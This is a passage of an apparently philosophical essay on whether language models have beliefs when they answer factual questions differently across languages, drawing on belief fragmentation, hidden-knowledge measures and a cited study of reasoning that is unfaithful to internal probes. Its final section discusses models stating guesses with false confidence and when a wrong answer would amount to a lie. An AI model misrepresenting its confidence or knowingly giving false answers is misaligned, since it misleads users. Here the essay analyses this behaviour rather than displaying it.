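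The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel treats a belief as a cluster of dispositions to speak, act and react in ways that people consider typical of the belief. Someone with only some of these dispositions is in between believing and not believing. In an example of his that Elga and Rayo quote, Juliet sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, but her spontaneous judgments of people are systematically racist. By this standard, a model mostly believes that the answer is Saudi Arabia if it gives that answer in most languages, accepts it as true and draws the right conclusions from it, even if it answers wrongly in English.

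A degree of belief doesn't show where the failures occur. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who picks bearded men from police lineups but helps an artist draw a beardless face, and a second witness who does the reverse. Both are equally divided about the beard, but we would expect them to behave very differently. Elga and Rayo therefore use access tables for the details and Schwitzgebel's view as a rough guide to when the ordinary word "believes" is appropriate. The same approach seems right for language models.

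Another option is to give what people say priority over what they do when deciding what they believe. Marley-Payne describes and rejects this view in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*. It would settle what Juliet believes, but not what a model believes when its answers conflict with each other.

### Four causes, four descriptions

The right description of the model depends on why it answered "Egypt" in English. The table applies the four explanations to this one case.

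| Why the English answer differs | Description that fits best | Observation that would help decide |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no stored fact to use in English | One belief, available only in Arabic, and no belief in English | It also answers "Egypt" for invented people with similar names |
| The model stored the fact but fails to reach or express it | Knows but cannot say | Its internal vectors favor "Saudi Arabia" during the English question |
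| The model favors "Saudi Arabia" in both languages, but weakly in English | One belief, with less confidence in English | "Saudi Arabia" is its most common answer over many English attempts |
| The model learned contradictory accounts from Arabic and English texts | Two beliefs, or one belief about a disagreement | Whether it can report both accounts in each language |

If the model has nothing stored about Al Shashai for English, its answer "Egypt" is probably a guess from the sound of his name. If it instead learned a false claim about him from English text, it should answer "Egypt" more often for him than for invented people, and it would be more accurate to say that the model has two beliefs.

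"Knows but cannot say" needs a stricter test, because we could otherwise use it to excuse any wrong answer. *Inside-Out*, by Gekhman and colleagues (2025), supplies a definition of hidden knowledge. It starts with a set $\Omega$ of pairs, each with a right answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde a$ to a question *q*. For any method *S* of scoring answers, the model's knowledge of the question is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

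$$K_q(S)=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbf{1}\,[\,S(q,a)>S(q,\tilde a)\,]$$

The score can come from the model's outputs, such as the probability it gives each answer, or from a probe on its internal vectors. Knowledge is hidden if the internal score gives a higher *K* than any output score. Suppose the wrong answers are Egypt, Jordan, Iraq and Kuwait. If the model's English probabilities rank Saudi Arabia below Egypt and Jordan but above Iraq and Kuwait, *K* is 0.5. If a probe ranks Saudi Arabia above all four, *K* is 1, and the model has hidden knowledge of this fact in English.

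As a control, the probe should fail on invented people. But a negative result for Al Shashai doesn't show that the fact is missing. The model may not have retrieved it for the English question but may still give it after reasoning in Arabic. In that case, "knows, but not when asked in English" is more accurate than "cannot say". Either way, the model is a counterexample to the principle behind Kripke's stronger version, that someone who doesn't agree with a sentence doesn't believe it.

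When the model favors the same answer in two languages but is less confident in one, degrees of belief describe it best. Elga and Rayo's *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* represents one state of mind as a family of probability assignments, one for each condition in which the person has to choose. The model might give Saudi Arabia a probability of 0.95 in Arabic and 0.6 in English, and it seems reasonable to call this one belief. If the English probability were 0.2, with the rest spread thinly over ten other countries, Saudi Arabia could still be the most common answer, but by the model's own probabilities it would be more likely wrong than right, so "belief" would be too strong. If the model declined to answer in English, Salmón would say that it both believes the fact and suspends judgment on it.

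Asking a model the same question repeatedly can't always show whether it is unsure or is reproducing a disagreement in its sources. If 60 percent of English texts called Al Shashai Saudi and 40 percent called him Egyptian, a model that reproduced those shares would give the same mix of answers as one that was unsure. Asking the model about the disagreement would help. A model that can explain in both languages that Arabic and English sources differ has a single, consistent view of the dispute, even if it puts a different country first in each. GPT-4 seemed close to this on Crimea, since it could give both claims in Russian. If a model can give only one of the accounts in each language, "two beliefs" is the better description.

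### Showing the model both answers

A direct test would be to show the model both of its answers and ask which is right. In Egan's example, Lucille can't name the youngest child in *The Sound of Music*, but when asked whether it is Gretl, she says yes at once. Similarly, if in English the model fails to name Saudi Arabia but reliably picks it over Egypt, it has information that the open question did not bring out.

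The test needs controls because a model may favor the last answer it reads or the one the user seems to prefer. Researchers could reverse the order of the answers, hide which language each came from, and sometimes replace the right answer with a plausible wrong one. They should also ask the final question in both languages. If the model saw both answers and still chose Saudi Arabia in Arabic and Egypt in English, the comparison would not have resolved the inconsistency.

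In related experiments, models that combined their own answers from many languages became more consistent across languages, but partly by repeating the same mistakes. Models given two conflicting articles tended to follow the one in the language of the question. A model may therefore settle on one answer without good grounds, or not settle on one at all.

When a fact has one right answer, the model should try to settle on one answer across languages. Egan suggests that a good way to resolve an inconsistency is to compare the evidence for each belief and give up the one with less support. A model can rarely check where it learned something, although prompting it to consider a fact's origin did improve its answers. But it shouldn't settle on a single emergency number for every country, or a single inventor when historians disagree.

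The choice would show what the model can work out from both answers, which may differ from what it believed before. As soon as Lewis put his fragments together, he came to believe that the street and the railroad both run northeast–southwest. But a conversation normally doesn't change a model's weights, so the model may answer "Egypt" again the next time someone asks in English.

### Whether the model has beliefs at all

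All of this assumes that the model has beliefs. A skeptic would say that it only reproduces what speakers of each language write, so it no more contradicts itself than a library does when two of its books disagree. This view has some support. The training objective rewards predicting text whether or not the text is true, and models change their answers when a prompt gives them a role, as GPT-4 did on disputed territories.

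The view is wrong if taken literally, because models answered some Persian questions correctly after researchers had removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject, so they could not have been repeating Persian writers. A more careful skeptic could say that the model uses what it learned from every language to predict what a Persian writer would say. But to do this, it has to carry information about the world from one language to another and use it in sentences it has never read, which is much of what we want to describe when we ask what a model believes.

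The rest of the dispute is partly about the word "belief". In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) invite readers who reserve "belief" for more respectable states to read "information" instead, because the questions about how a mind stores it remain. Lewis applies his account to encyclopedias and data banks as well as people, and speaks of what is true "according to" them. We could likewise say that Al Shashai is Saudi according to the model when it answers in Arabic, without deciding whether the model believes anything.

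The term "information" works well for birthplaces and capitals, but it doesn't cover whether the model accepts one answer over another. This matters for disputed questions, where there is more reason to doubt that the model has beliefs. A model that gives each side's account to that side's speakers may know what people say without accepting any of it. An answer that stayed the same across languages and roles, and that the model relied on when it had to act, would be better evidence that the model has a view of its own.

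A model that gives different answers in different languages might also be described as more than one believer. Egan asks how divided a mind can be before we should speak of more than one subject, and finds no clear boundary. English and French seem too closely connected in current models to justify speaking of two believers, since edits in one language often carry over to the other. This is less clear for languages as far apart as English and Chinese, but models share many representations of meaning even between these.

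### Errors and misrepresentations

Pierre is sincere in both languages, so contradictory answers alone don't show dishonesty. A factually wrong answer misrepresents what the model holds only if the model has different information, or less confidence, than the answer conveys. If the model has nothing stored in English and says flatly that Al Shashai is Egyptian, it gets his country wrong and presents a guess as knowledge. "I'm not sure, but possibly Egypt" would still be inaccurate but would not mislead anyone about the model's confidence.

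Hidden knowledge is the clearest case of misrepresentation, because the model answers "Egypt" while its internal vectors favor "Saudi Arabia". This isn't a lie if the model simply failed to turn the right answer into output. To show that the model lied, we would need evidence that it used the right answer in choosing to give a different one, for example because the prompt rewarded a false answer.

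Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, tried to measure this kind of mismatch in mathematics. They translated 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants into French and Greek, and trained a probe to predict from a model's internal vectors whether a problem had a solution. A single probe for all the languages worked about as well as separate ones, or better. They then checked whether the model's written reasoning agreed with the probe. The table shows the percentage agreement on the unsolvable problems.

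| Model and language | Told to solve the problem | Also told that it may be unsolvable |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, English | 27.1 | 76.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Greek | 28.7 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, English | 48.4 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, Greek | 53.5 | 83.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 40.0 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Greek | 30.5 | 52.3 |

Zoumpoulidi and colleagues conclude that multilingual models are less faithful to their internal beliefs in English than in languages with less training text. But the differences between languages are small compared with the effect of the instruction. Much of the mismatch seems to arise because the models follow the prompt's instruction to solve the problem. The probe also learned from the true labels, not from what the model treats as true, so some mismatches may be reasoning mistakes rather than answers that contradict the model's beliefs.

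When the model favors the right answer only weakly, sampling a wrong one is an ordinary error. The wrong answer becomes misleading if the model states it as confidently as its Arabic answer, as models often do. Combining several sampled answers would correct many such errors, but the model should still express its doubt.

When sources conflict, a model can mislead without saying anything false. A Russian answer that credits Popov with inventing the radio and an Italian one that credits Marconi may both be defensible, but each leaves out a competing claim that the model could have reported. A model that named only Marconi in every language would be consistent, but it still wouldn't tell readers about the dispute.
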